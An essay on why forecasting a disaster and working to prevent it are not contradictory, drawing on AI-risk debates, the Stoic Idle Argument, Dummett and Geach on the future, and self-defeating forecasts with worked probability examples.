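# Why predicting an outcome and trying to prevent it are not contradictory

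## The objection and the ideas needed to assess it

A warning is a forecast of harm, published so that people will act to prevent or reduce it. Engineers, epidemiologists, climate scientists and AI researchers issue warnings, and many of them also work on the remedy. Critics often find this combination suspicious, because saying that a disaster is coming sounds like a claim to know the future, whereas working to stop it only makes sense if the future is still open. They conclude that the warner must be confused, insincere or bound to be wrong.

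Arguments over AI offer clear recent examples. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems overtake their makers within a few years and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. The group said it hoped none of this would happen. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, found that hope hard to reconcile with the story. In the post that opens Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang asked why the group would "implicitly frame it as inevitable", and not show readers where they could change the story, "if they actually want this scenario to not come to pass".

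A blunter version came in November 2026 from Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had just put at "maybe 20%" the chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic had earlier given more than 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade. Wennerberg could not match the numbers to the tone. Someone who really expected the apocalypse would be close to madness: "I wouldn't be making pretty charts about it!" (Wennerberg does accept that the researchers mean what they say. The puzzle, for Wennerberg, is why they have so much trouble convincing anybody else of it.)

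### Four different complaints

Huang and Wennerberg make different points. The objection is really four separate objections, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

**The charge of contradiction** is that a warner says a disaster will happen and also says they will stop it. This is a complaint about logic. If a warner states flatly both that the disaster will occur and that it will not, one of the statements is false, however sincere the warner is. Huang's question about inevitability belongs here, as does the case of Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". (The alignment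 problem is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Three years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book of warning, which would be an odd thing to do if the outcome were already settled.

The charge of insincerity is that the warner's behaviour shows they don't believe their own warning. In one version, a person who truly thought the disaster certain would give up, so continued effort reveals private doubt. In the other, which is closer to Wennerberg's, a true believer would do something far more drastic than research. Wennerberg contrasts researchers with Stop AI, a protest group some of whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and remarks that nobody would accuse them of not believing it.

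Other critics question motives rather than behaviour. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists common suspicions about AI companies that call their own products dangerous: they want the products to look powerful, to distract the public from present harms, or to bring in rules that only large companies can meet. Alexander replies that people with no such stake are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is decent evidence against the idea that the fear is a sales technique, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified. It also would not satisfy Wennerberg, who never doubted the researchers' motives.

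One version of the objection concerns cause and effect: if people listen to a warning, it will turn out to be wrong. Some forecasts don't affect what they predict. Huang's host at Reboot gives the example of the public guessing at the next pope, which had no influence on who was chosen. A warning, however, is published to influence the outcome. A forecast is *self-defeating* if publishing it makes the predicted event less likely, and *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the event more likely. People who publish a warning hope it will be self-defeating but risk making it self-fulfilling. Huang worried that *AI 2027* could be self-fulfilling, because a story in which the future simply happens to people may discourage the readers who could change it. A friend of Huang's in AI safety did come away from it depressed. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling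 prophecy* addresses a narrower fear, that AI systems will learn bad behaviour from stories about bad AI. The group replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" of what those systems learn from, and that getting people to think about AI futures does more good than the story could do harm.

The oldest familiar case of a self-defeating forecast is in the Hebrew Bible. God orders the prophet Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh, a great Assyrian city. Jonah sails in the opposite direction because he suspects that the inhabitants will repent and that God will then forgive them. He eventually announces, without conditions, that the city will fall in forty days. The inhabitants repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious.

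It is a pity that people usually cite other stories about warnings instead of Jonah's. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1998) listed the myths that shape how we respond to warnings: Chicken Little, who panicked over nothing; the boy who cried wolf so often that nobody came when there was one; and Cassandra, who was always right but never believed. In none of these does anyone heed a true warning in time. The people of Nineveh heeded Jonah's, and their city was still standing after the forty days he had given it, as it would also have been if he had invented the warning.

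One objection is that the warning can't be tested, because the warner claims to have been right if the disaster happens and to have prevented it if it doesn't. This is a complaint about evidence, and people make it about successes as readily as about failures. When readers told the economist Steven Levitt that preparation had averted the Year 2000 computer problem, he replied in Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?*, "That just doesn't ring true to me." Defenders of the warnings about the ozone layer have to answer the same suspicion.

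Levitt's complaint is easy to confuse with a related one about vague or distant predictions. An essay from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, accuses professional catastrophists of keeping "their timing vague, their event horizons distant". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a more careful version of this criticism against Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that a theory of how AI training goes wrong should also predict something about today's systems, and that a theory which predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do is "functionally unfalsifiable". It does not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. This criticism would hold even if nobody intended to respond to the warning, and it could be met by making sharper predictions beforehand. Levitt's doubt is harder to resolve because doing so requires some way of finding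 out what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

The four complaints need separate treatment. Two statements can be consistent even if the speaker believes neither of them. A sincere speaker may still publish a number that becomes false because it was published. And a speaker who is consistent, sincere and careful about the effects of publication can still make a forecast that no observation could count against.

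### Forecasts, probabilities and calibration

A *forecast*, as the word is used here, states the *probability* of an event, usually within some period, as a number from 0% (it cannot happen) to 100% (it must happen). People who hear a frightening forecast tend to forget the numbers in between. Alexander has put his own probability of an AI catastrophe at 33%, and in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* he explains, "In most futures, we get through okay". Likewise, Shlegeris's 20% leaves an 80% chance of a year without that sort of disruption. Neither of them has said that the disaster *will* happen, so the complaint about contradiction already looks a little different.

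A single outcome can hardly refute a probability. If someone gives a disaster a 33% chance and it does not occur, that was the likelier result. We can, however, check a forecaster's long record for *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* illustrates this with superforecasters, people with exceptional records on questions about world events. When one of them gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of those happened. Calibration therefore describes a forecaster's general practice, not any single estimate. It is hard to apply to disasters without precedent, since nobody has a track record on human extinction, and a good record on ceasefires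 is at best indirect evidence of skill at predicting something so different.

### The three forecasts inside a warning

Warnings add a further complication because the probability of the harm depends on people's *response*, meaning whatever they do to prevent or reduce the harm. The question "how likely is the disaster?" by itself therefore has at least three good answers.

The *baseline forecast* is the probability of the harm if nobody responds. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, seems to have had something like this in mind when he answered Huang's post. By Huang's account in Reboot, he said that policy recommendations would follow later and would make more sense to people who first understood "where we're headed by default". (Huang's retort was that he could have waited and published the two together.)

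A *conditional forecast* is the probability of the harm given some stated response, or given none, so the baseline is one of many conditional forecasts. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (summarised by the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped), is a conditional forecast. It leaves open how likely anyone is to build it, so a reader could accept the title and still expect humanity to be fine because they think governments will stop anyone from building it.

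The *overall forecast* is the single probability a forecaster gives after taking into account the chance of each response. It is the forecast you would want if you could do nothing about the danger and only wanted to know what to expect.

A short formula connects the three. Let *r* be the risk without a response, *s* the risk with one, and *q* the chance that people respond. Then

overall risk = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*

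Suppose the risk of harm is 60% if nobody responds (*r*) and 10% if people do (*s*). Suppose also that people are not paying much attention, so the chance that they respond (*q*) is only 20%. Out of 100 possible futures, nobody responds in 80, and the harm occurs in 60% of those, or 48. People respond in the other 20, and the harm occurs in 10% of those, or 2. The harm therefore occurs in 50 of the 100 futures, so the overall risk is 50%.

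Then someone publishes a warning that raises *q* to 80%. Out of 100 futures, people don't respond in 20, and the harm occurs in 12 of those. They respond in the other 80, and the harm occurs in 8 of those. The overall risk has dropped to 20%.

| Forecast | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|
| Baseline: nobody responds (*r*) | 60% |
| Conditional: people respond (*s*) | 10% |
| Overall, when the chance of a response (*q*) is 20% | 50% |
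| Overall, when the chance of a response is 80% | 20% |

Before the warning goes out, one person can consistently hold the first three of these estimates, "60% if we do nothing, 10% if we act, and 50% as things stand." They describe the same set of a hundred possible futures. The 60% applies to the futures in which we do nothing, the 10% to those in which we act, and the 50% to the whole set. The warning changes *q*, and therefore the overall figure, but the 60% and the 10% stay the same.

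The formula also shows how much a warning can reduce the risk. Rearranging it gives *r* − *q* × (*r* − *s*), so in this example each extra percentage point on the chance of a response lowers the risk by half a point. The size of the reduction depends on the gap between *r* and *s*. If the response did no good, *s* would equal *r*, the term with *q* would be zero, and the warner really would have no reason to give the warning.

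Much of the confusion comes from people quoting one of these numbers without saying which. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is most naturally read as an overall forecast, which would already include some allowance for the efforts of people like Hubinger. The numbers are even harder to tell apart when the person giving the warning doubts that anyone will respond. Someone who accepts the 60% and the 10% but puts the chance of a response at 1% arrives at an overall risk of 59.5%, which is easy to confuse with the baseline in conversation. With a higher baseline, the same person may well round the result up to "it is going to happen".

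The example treats the response as all or nothing, whereas real responses usually come in degrees. We can easily include these by giving each possible response its own risk, weighting that risk by the probability of the response, and adding the results. A harder problem is that *q* depends on what the forecaster publishes. If a forecaster announces the honest overall figure of 50% and the announcement raises *q* to 80%, the correct figure becomes 20%.

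## Whether a person can consistently expect a harm and work against it

The charge that predicting an outcome contradicts trying to prevent it is much older than probability theory. Ancient Greek philosophers had an argument that nobody has any reason to work for or against an outcome that is already certain to happen. Anyone who accepts this argument should find it absurd to see a doctor, which was the Greeks' example, or to warn people of a harm.

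### The Idle Argument

The Greeks called it the *argos logos*, or Idle Argument, because people who followed it would never do anything. The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. It has four steps:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
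3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need fate. The rest follows as before if we assume only that the statement "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. This version is harder to dismiss, because many people who don't believe in fate do believe that a statement about next year is already either true or false, even if nobody knows which.

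Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, thought that everything was fated and still rejected the argument. He allowed that some outcomes might be fixed whatever a person does, such as Socrates dying on a certain day. Others are fated together with something else. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because his sleeping with a woman is fated too. The English translation calls such pairs "condestinate". Recovering and calling the doctor can be such a pair, and then step 1 is false, because you will recover only if you also call the doctor, which you are fated to do.

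Chrysippus used one rather different example, the wrestler Milo, who cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. McGrath (1973), in *Professor Geach and the future*, objects that this confuses two kinds of impossibility. Wrestling without an opponent makes no sense, but people sometimes recover without a doctor. The link between doctor and recovery is causal. McGrath nonetheless thinks Chrysippus was right on the main point, because an outcome fixed in advance still depends on its causes.

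According to Cicero, Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, argued that if every event follows from earlier causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded, not everything is fated. This is a serious objection to Chrysippus's view of the world, but it concerns whether the patient was free to call the doctor, not whether the doctor's treatment works. Even in a completely determined world, a flood warning could help cause an evacuation, and the evacuation could help people survive. Someone who doesn't believe in free will can therefore issue warnings without contradicting themselves.

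### The air-raid shelter

The Idle Argument still has defenders and critics, and *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) remarks that it has outlasted better-known arguments for the same conclusion. It has also been used outside philosophy. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls that it was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. When the siren sounds and you set off for the shelter, a fatalist tells you not to bother, because either a bomb will kill you tonight or it won't. If it will, your precautions won't work, and if it won't, you don't need them. People even applied this to individual bombs, which either had your number on them or did not.

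Some philosophers try to block the fatalist's argument at the start by denying that "You will be killed tonight" is true or false yet. Dummett thinks this achieves little, because the fatalist can begin again with "Either that statement is going to become true or it is going to become false." He also accepts the fatalist's claim that if a bomb does kill you, any precautions you took did not work.

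The mistake is in what the fatalist makes of survival. The reasoning there is as follows:

- You will not be killed tonight.
- So if you take no precautions, you will not be killed.
- So taking precautions will not be what saves you.

The argument depends on what "if" means. Logicians often use a weak version, on which "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. On that reading the middle line does follow from the top one, because a conditional whose second part is true cannot be false. But the middle line is then a very weak claim. Suppose you go to the shelter. "You take no precautions" is false, so every weak conditional that begins with it is true, including both "If you take no precautions, you will not be killed" and "If you take no precautions, you will be killed". A believer in shelters would claim the second. Since the two can be true together, the fatalist can't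 use one to rule out the other, and the last line doesn't follow.

The fatalist could use a stronger "if", so that the middle line describes what *would* happen to you if you stayed in the street. The last line then follows from the middle one, but the middle one no longer follows from the top, because the reason you will survive may be that you will go to the shelter. The argument seems to work only because it uses the weak meaning at one step and the strong meaning at the next.

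Dummett prefers to answer the fatalist with the weak "if", because philosophers have had great trouble explaining the strong one. The weak "if" is enough to refute the fatalist, but it doesn't show that shelters work. Someone who wore a lucky hat and survived could truthfully say "If I wear the hat, I won't be killed" and, in the weak sense, "If I don't wear it, I will be." To find out whether shelters work better than hats, we need evidence about causes, such as the death rates of people who used shelters and people who did not.

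Anyone who calls prevention pointless because the disaster will either happen or not makes the same mistake. If the disaster happens, the effort failed, but if it doesn't, the effort may have been useless or may have prevented it.

### What "going to happen" means

Even people who are not fatalists can feel that "The dam is going to burst, and we are going to stop it" contradicts itself. The difficulty comes from the words "going to".

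Dummett gives the example of a notice that English newspapers used to print: "The marriage that was arranged between X and Y will not now take place." The word "now" would be very strange if the future tense always described what eventually happens. The notice describes a change in the couple's plans. Anyone who said a month earlier that they were going to get married was right, even though no wedding followed. But if somebody had bet a month earlier that they wouldn't marry on that date, what happened on the day would decide who won, whatever the couple were planning when the bet was made.

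"It is going to happen" can be a baseline forecast, which describes where present causes are heading, or an overall forecast, which describes what will actually occur. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days. The city did not fall, so his announcement was false as an overall forecast, but it may have been accurate as a baseline forecast when he arrived.

A dam can be heading for collapse and still not collapse if engineers repair it. These two claims would contradict each other only if both described the final outcome, and the first describes only the dam's current course.

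The philosopher Peter Geach rejected this solution. He thought that "going to happen" had a single relevant meaning and that the future itself could change. In *The Future*, he wrote that "not everything that was going to happen eventually did happen," and gave the people of Nineveh as one example. He developed the idea in *Providence and Evil* (1977), which Todd (2016) quotes at length in *On Behalf of a Mutable Future*. In one of Geach's examples, an aeroplane is going to crash into the sea and drown a hundred people, but the pilot makes a daring manoeuvre, and from then on the plane is going to land safely. On Geach's view, it was simply true before the manoeuvre that the plane would crash, and it stopped being true afterwards.

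Ordinary speech gives Geach some support. He observes that even a man who claims to be a fatalist will not accept that an accident caused by a neighbour's bungling was going to happen anyway. The man will reply, "You could see it was going to happen. Why didn't you stop it?" Nobody would hear this reply as a contradiction.

Geach also argued from the nature of prevention. He concludes that to prevent an event is to stop something that was going to happen, because people don't prevent everything that fails to happen. He recalls a schoolboy's essay on the uses of pins, which said that they save lives every year by not being swallowed. This is funny because the people supposedly saved were never going to die of swallowing pins. The obvious reply to Geach is that the plane was only ever going to crash *unless something prevented it*. This reply explains "going to happen" as "what will happen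 unless prevented". If Geach is right about prevention, that explanation is circular, because "prevented" has to be explained in terms of what was going to happen.

McGrath replied a few months after Geach's article that a prevented event was never part of the future. The future consists of what will happen, just as the past consists of what has happened. When we say that something "was going to happen" but didn't, we may mean that somebody planned it, like the assassination of Hitler. Or we may mean that it would have happened if nobody had stepped in, as in McGrath's example of the lonely death of Alexander Selkirk, the sailor marooned on a Pacific island. Neither meaning requires the future to change. If I snatch a child from the path of a car, the child would have been killed without me, but if the future is settled, it was also always true that I would get there in time.

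Jonathan Kvanvig turned this sort of reply into a definition. As Todd restates it, one event prevents another if it is enough to stop the other from happening, and the other would have happened without it. This avoids the circularity because it doesn't use the phrase "going to", but Todd thinks the definition has other problems. Most people in Los Angeles went to bed at a normal hour last night. If they had all stayed up, there would have been more car crashes and fights today. By the definition, their going to bed prevented those crashes and fights, which sounds as silly as the essay on pins. Todd concludes that Geach's account at least deserves a hearing.

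The Los Angeles case is a good counterexample to a definition of the English word "prevent", but it does little to show that the future changes. A forecaster can also avoid the difficulty by not using "prevent". The forecast "The plane will crash if the pilot leaves the controls alone" specifies the inaction that would lead to the crash. It doesn't rely on any notion of prevention, and it remains true after the plane has landed.

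Geach's view also has a serious problem. Andreoletti and Spolaore (2021), in *The future ain't what it used to be*, describe a hiker, Anne, who catches a stone just before it would have rolled over a cliff and hit Bob. If the future literally changed, then the moment of impact first contained Bob's injury and later did not. Many philosophers think of time as a single line on which all moments are equally real. On that view the claim is a contradiction, because the same moment both contains the injury and lacks it. The main solution Andreoletti and Spolaore explore is a second dimension of time, along which the whole ordinary timeline can change. They think this makes Geach's view coherent but do not adopt it themselves. Bonomi (2023), in *Non-Persistent Truths*, approaches the question through language and argues that we can properly evaluate the same utterance as true at one time and not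 at another.

If Geach or Bonomi is right, the charge of contradiction fails, because a warning can be true when somebody gives it and untrue later. But a warner doesn't need such an ambitious theory, because the two meanings of "going to" already answer the charge. Geach also had trouble with the case that matters most for forecasters. When critics pointed out that a bet on a horse depends on which horse actually wins, he answered that he was "not sure how to analyse the betting situation". We score forecasts the same way as bets, so if a plane doesn't crash, someone who gave a 90% chance of a crash gets no credit just because it was once pointing at the sea.

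### When the contradiction is real

The critics are right when the person predicting an event knows that it will occur, because it is contradictory to suppose that somebody knows this and that they or someone else then prevents the event. William Hasker, a philosopher of religion whom Todd discusses, asked whether God could use knowledge of the future to give advice. Suppose that Susan asks God which of two men to marry. If God already knows whom she will marry, Hasker argues, it is too late for that knowledge to guide the advice, because God knows of the marriage together with everything that led to it, including any advice Susan received.

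Another philosopher, David Hunt, found this odd. Hasker admits that *limited* knowledge of the future can be useful, so Hunt questioned why knowing more should make God worse off. At least for human forecasters, foresight is useful when it leaves out what someone will do in response. Knowing that a plane will crash unless the pilot acts is valuable because it leaves open whether the pilot will act. If the forecast already included everything that everybody will do, nobody could use it to change the outcome.

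Dummett reaches a similar result by looking at what a person can believe. He lists three beliefs that we never hold together:

- Doing a certain thing makes a later event more likely.
- It is in my power to do that thing or not.
- I can know whether the event will happen without knowing whether I intend to do the thing.

Someone who warns of a harm must believe that a response would help bring about a safe outcome and that people are able to respond that way. They must then give up the idea that they could know the outcome without first knowing what people will do.

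Most of Dummett's paper is about a stranger case that helps explain why the future is special. A tribal chief dances so that young men on a lion hunt will be brave, and he keeps dancing after the hunt is over but before anyone has reported back. We could test the chief by challenging him to dance after he has heard that the men were cowards. We can't set an equivalent test for someone running to an air-raid shelter, because we would already have to know that she was going to die that night, and we couldn't know that without first knowing whether she was going to take shelter.

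The same conclusion follows from the formula in which *r* is the risk without a response, *s* the risk with one, and *q* the chance that people respond. If the response does not make matters worse, the overall risk can be 100% only if *r* is 100% and either the response is useless or there is no chance that anyone responds. A person who is certain of the harm even after accounting for every response must therefore think either that nothing would help or that nobody will do anything that would. Neither belief is consistent with working on a remedy in the hope that it will succeed. With any less certainty, there is no contradiction. For example, a person who puts the overall risk at 99% accepts that the harm may not happen and can try to make that more likely.

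A person can consistently say "It will happen, and we could stop it, but we won't," because what people will do is different from what they are able to do. Yudkowsky's remark that humanity would not even try very hard to solve the alignment problem is a similar statement. It conflicts with his writing a book of warning only if we read it as a certain prediction about everyone, himself included, rather than as an expression of deep pessimism.

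People can also be certain of one event and work against another. A forecaster who is sure that a hurricane will reach the coast tomorrow can spend today getting people out of its way, because it is not certain that anyone will die.

### Why someone might try against the odds

People can hold consistent views without being sincere, so showing consistency does not answer the charge that anyone who really expected disaster would give up or do something desperate. A numerical example helps show what expecting disaster does and does not commit a person to.

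An engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that an old dam will burst this winter and kill 2,000 people. The town only has time to add some drainage, which would cost $20 million and reduce the chance to 85%. The drainage would therefore prevent a burst in only five out of 100 such winters.

To find the expected benefit, we multiply the reduction in probability by the size of the loss:

(90% − 85%) × 2,000 deaths = 100 deaths avoided, on average

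That comes to $200,000 for each life, which is cheap by the public safety standards of rich countries. So the engineer has good reason to press for the drainage even while expecting the dam to burst anyway. If it does burst, visitors who see the ruined town and the new pipes that failed to protect it may well conclude that the engineer was a fool, but the decision will still have been a good one.

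The calculation uses only the difference between the two probabilities. Cutting a risk from 6% to 1% would save the same number of people on average as cutting it from 90% to 85%, so thinking the disaster very likely is not in itself a reason to stop working to prevent it. A person would have reason to stop if they believed that the work made no difference, or that the money and time would do more good elsewhere. Someone who says "If you really thought we were doomed, you would give up" is confusing pessimism with helplessness. Dummett's chief, similarly, need only think that the men are more often brave when he dances, not that his dancing guarantees bravery.

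This reasoning works only if someone can defend the estimate of five percentage points. If a person claims a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an unimaginably large loss, the same multiplication can justify almost anything, and many people who would pay for the drainage would reasonably reject that conclusion.

The demand for desperate behaviour fails for a similar reason. Chaining oneself to a company's gates, like the protesters Wennerberg mentions, may well show belief more convincingly than doing research. But it is the better choice only if it lowers the risk more than research or quiet conversations with officials would. Even a frightened engineer would write a calm report if they thought it would persuade the town council to fund the drainage and shouting would not.

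We can still learn something about what people expect from their behaviour, especially from choices whose value doesn't depend on whether their work succeeds. If the engineer buys a house directly below the dam and moves in for the winter, we may fairly doubt the 90% estimate. We learn less from whether the engineer campaigns for drainage, because that also depends on the engineer's views of drainage and the council.

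### Predicting what you yourself will do

Suppose now that the engineer runs the water company and can order the drainage herself instead of asking other people to act. The dam has a 90% chance of bursting if she leaves it alone and an 85% chance if she drains it. If a journalist asks how likely it is to burst, to give an overall forecast she would need a probability that she will order the work, and she has not yet decided whether to do so.

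Liu and Price pose the question about a person who is deciding whether to do something and believes it 70% probable that she will. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that such a probability has no place in her thinking while she is deciding. Levi calls his answer "deliberation crowds out prediction".

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) sets out one argument that it does, which depends on a common way of measuring belief. If you will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, you think the chance of rain is about 30%. Now suppose you don't much mind whether you go for a walk this afternoon, and someone offers you a ticket for $90 that pays $100 if you do. You buy the ticket, take the walk and make $10. You would be just as glad to pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if you stay in. If these prices measured your beliefs,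 you would be assigning a 90% chance to each of two things that cannot both happen. The prices depend on how much you stand to gain and what you would like to do, and hardly at all on how likely you think you are to do it.

The other argument is that the probability would be of no use to you anyway. To decide about the drainage, the head of the water company compares a 90% risk with an 85% risk and considers the cost. Adding "and I am 70% likely to order it" does not change that comparison. Levi himself stresses this argument. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he complains that Rabinowicz makes the thesis sound too strong. He and Spohn say that probabilities for one's own options are of no use in deliberation, but they do not say that having them is, without further assumptions, incoherent.

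Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. James Joyce, another critic, thinks the betting argument relies on a poor way of measuring belief, because the offer of a bet gives you a new reason to take the walk and so disturbs the belief it was meant to reveal. This disturbance doesn't prove that there was no belief to begin with. Joyce also holds that people have beliefs about what they are about to decide, and that these beliefs are peculiar because they help make themselves true. Alan Hájek rejects the thesis outright in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

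Liu and Price side with Levi against Hájek. They connect the thesis with a more general fact about how we know our own minds. If you ask me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window instead of examining my thoughts. Similarly, if you ask me what I am going to do this afternoon and I haven't decided, I naturally answer by thinking about what *to* do. But much of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the thesis holds if we define belief by betting behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, and that we can trivially extend the definition so that the thesis fails. Joyce's disagreement with the other side then comes down largely to how he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

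This seems right, so a forecaster can usually give a probability without settling the debate. Whatever probability the head of the water company gives to her own decision, or even if she gives none, her overall figure must lie between 85% and 90%. For most people the range is far narrower. A researcher who is one of several hundred working on a danger might think that their own efforts lower the risk from 30.01% to 30%. They can publish "30%" without having decided whether to continue the work.

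The question matters when one person's choice makes a large difference, as with a pilot, a president or the head of a company. While such people are still deciding, the most helpful answer they can give is two conditional forecasts, one of the risk if they act and one of the risk if they don't. Once they have decided, they can give an overall figure that treats the decision as made, with some allowance for the plan going wrong. Dummett calls this kind of knowledge about the future "knowledge in intention". We have it because we have decided what to do, and we lose it if we change our minds.

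People who expect a harm should not use a prediction of their own inaction as a reason for inaction. Someone responsible for a dam may be reading the evidence honestly when they predict that they will never get round to the drainage and that the dam will therefore fail, but they could still order the work this afternoon. It is more reasonable to predict one's later behaviour and plan around it. A person who has abandoned six diets has good evidence about how the seventh will go, and may decide to keep no biscuits in the house. Likewise, a government that knows its enthusiasm fades after an election can put next year's flood money somewhere it will be hard to take back.

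Forecasting other people's decisions is different because we don't make them. The engineer who has to persuade a council can use its budget, its past votes and its members' statements to estimate the chance that it will pay for drainage. She can bet on the vote without the odd results of the walk, provided that she cannot influence it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that even an outsider with complete information about a free agent could not always predict the agent's choice. Real forecasters never have complete information, so they have to use probabilities anyway. A more ordinary difficulty is that the council may read the engineer's forecast before it votes.

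## When a published forecast changes the outcome, can it still be true?

If the town council reads the engineer's forecast before it votes on the drainage, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the outcome it describes. Some predictions that say flatly that something will happen must turn out wrong if they work as warnings. Critics conclude that this is true of every warning that works, but many forecasts that state a probability can still be right, because the forecaster can often choose a probability that already accounts for the forecast's effect. However, publishing that probability may leave people in more danger than publishing a false one.

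*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the usual example, which comes from the philosopher Roger Buck in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers read the forecast, believe it and switch land to other uses that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

The forecast affects the price only if growers believe it and act on it in ways that change the harvest. Growers who distrust the economist won't change their plans, and those who have already sown may have no other use for the land. If only a handful switch, the glut comes anyway and the economist is right. Growers who switch do so to avoid selling cheap wheat, and if enough of them switch, the forecast fails as a side effect.

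The Victorian logician John Venn called such forecasts "suicidal". In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, used the idea to argue that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his argument that any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the result. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton made the opposite case famous as the "self-fulfilling prophecy". In the stock example, a bank run, an economist with worthless theories predicts that a sound bank will collapse, its customers hurry to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses.

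### What makes a forecast self-defeating

Philosophers, who often call self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts *reflexive*, have defined them in several ways, and some of these definitions would exclude ordinary warnings.

Buck set four conditions:

- The forecast would have had the opposite truth value if its publication status had been different.
- Publication was necessary for people to form the beliefs that mattered.
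- People believed the forecast and acted on it.
- Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the forecaster or by those discussing the case.

The last condition fits the wheat economist, who only meant to describe the market, but it fits warnings poorly. If someone publishes a flood warning to get people out of their houses, it is not unexpected when they leave.

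Romanos, replying to Buck in 1973, proposed a simpler test. A forecast is reflexive if its wording and manner of publication helped cause it to come true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, points out that Romanos seems to require publication to be *sufficient* for the result, which would exclude nearly everything that involves chance. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith wins only if all ten coins favour Smith. The broadcast has made Jones very likely to win but has not guaranteed it, so on this reading the forecast is not reflexive.

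Kopec therefore calls a forecast *strongly* reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch it from true to false or from false to true, and *weakly* reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. A weakly reflexive forecast can still have an enormous effect, as it does in the election. Warnings are nearly always weakly reflexive, because an evacuation makes deaths less likely without ruling them out. Kopec is mainly concerned with how such forecasts distort the evidence for the theories behind them.

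Harel thinks that Romanos and Kopec include too many cases. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear next year. Editors report the prediction because the scientist is famous, without considering whether it is right, and their stories bring the total up to the predicted number. Publication made the forecast true, but nobody acted on what it said. Harel wants to study cases in which people respond to the *content* of a forecast, which clearly include warnings.

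Harel's definition applies to a theory that yields a series of predictions about the same quantity, such as the price of wheat next year and the year after. The theory is self-defeating for a group of people if an earlier prediction came true, the group believed a later one, and their reaction to that belief was enough to make the later one false. Harel compares two observable prices, whereas Buck had compared the actual price with the price there would have been if the economist had kept quiet, which nobody can observe.

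This makes the definition easier to apply to wheat than to a danger without precedent, for which there are no earlier predictions to check. The definition also still depends partly on the unobservable comparison, because we have to judge whether the reaction was enough to change the result. Harel gives the example of the snow leopard, which many scientists expected to die out soon but which lost its official endangered status in 2017. Harel credits conservation work prompted by the predictions. That may be right, but the change in status doesn't by itself rule out that the early predictions were too gloomy.

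Harel also requires more belief than a warning needs. A family may leave home because of a 20% chance of a flood without believing that the flood will happen. For warnings, the most useful definition combines Kopec's probabilities with Harel's attention to content.

### The forecast that allows for its own effect

A forecaster who expects a reaction can try to correct for it. Take again the harm that has a 60% chance if nobody responds and a 10% chance if people do. Suppose that a more alarming forecast makes people more likely to respond and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the chance of a response equals the published probability, *p*. The earlier formula for the overall risk then becomes

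actual risk = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

A rule like this is called a *response function*. It gives the actual probability of the event for each forecast that somebody might publish.

| Published forecast | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

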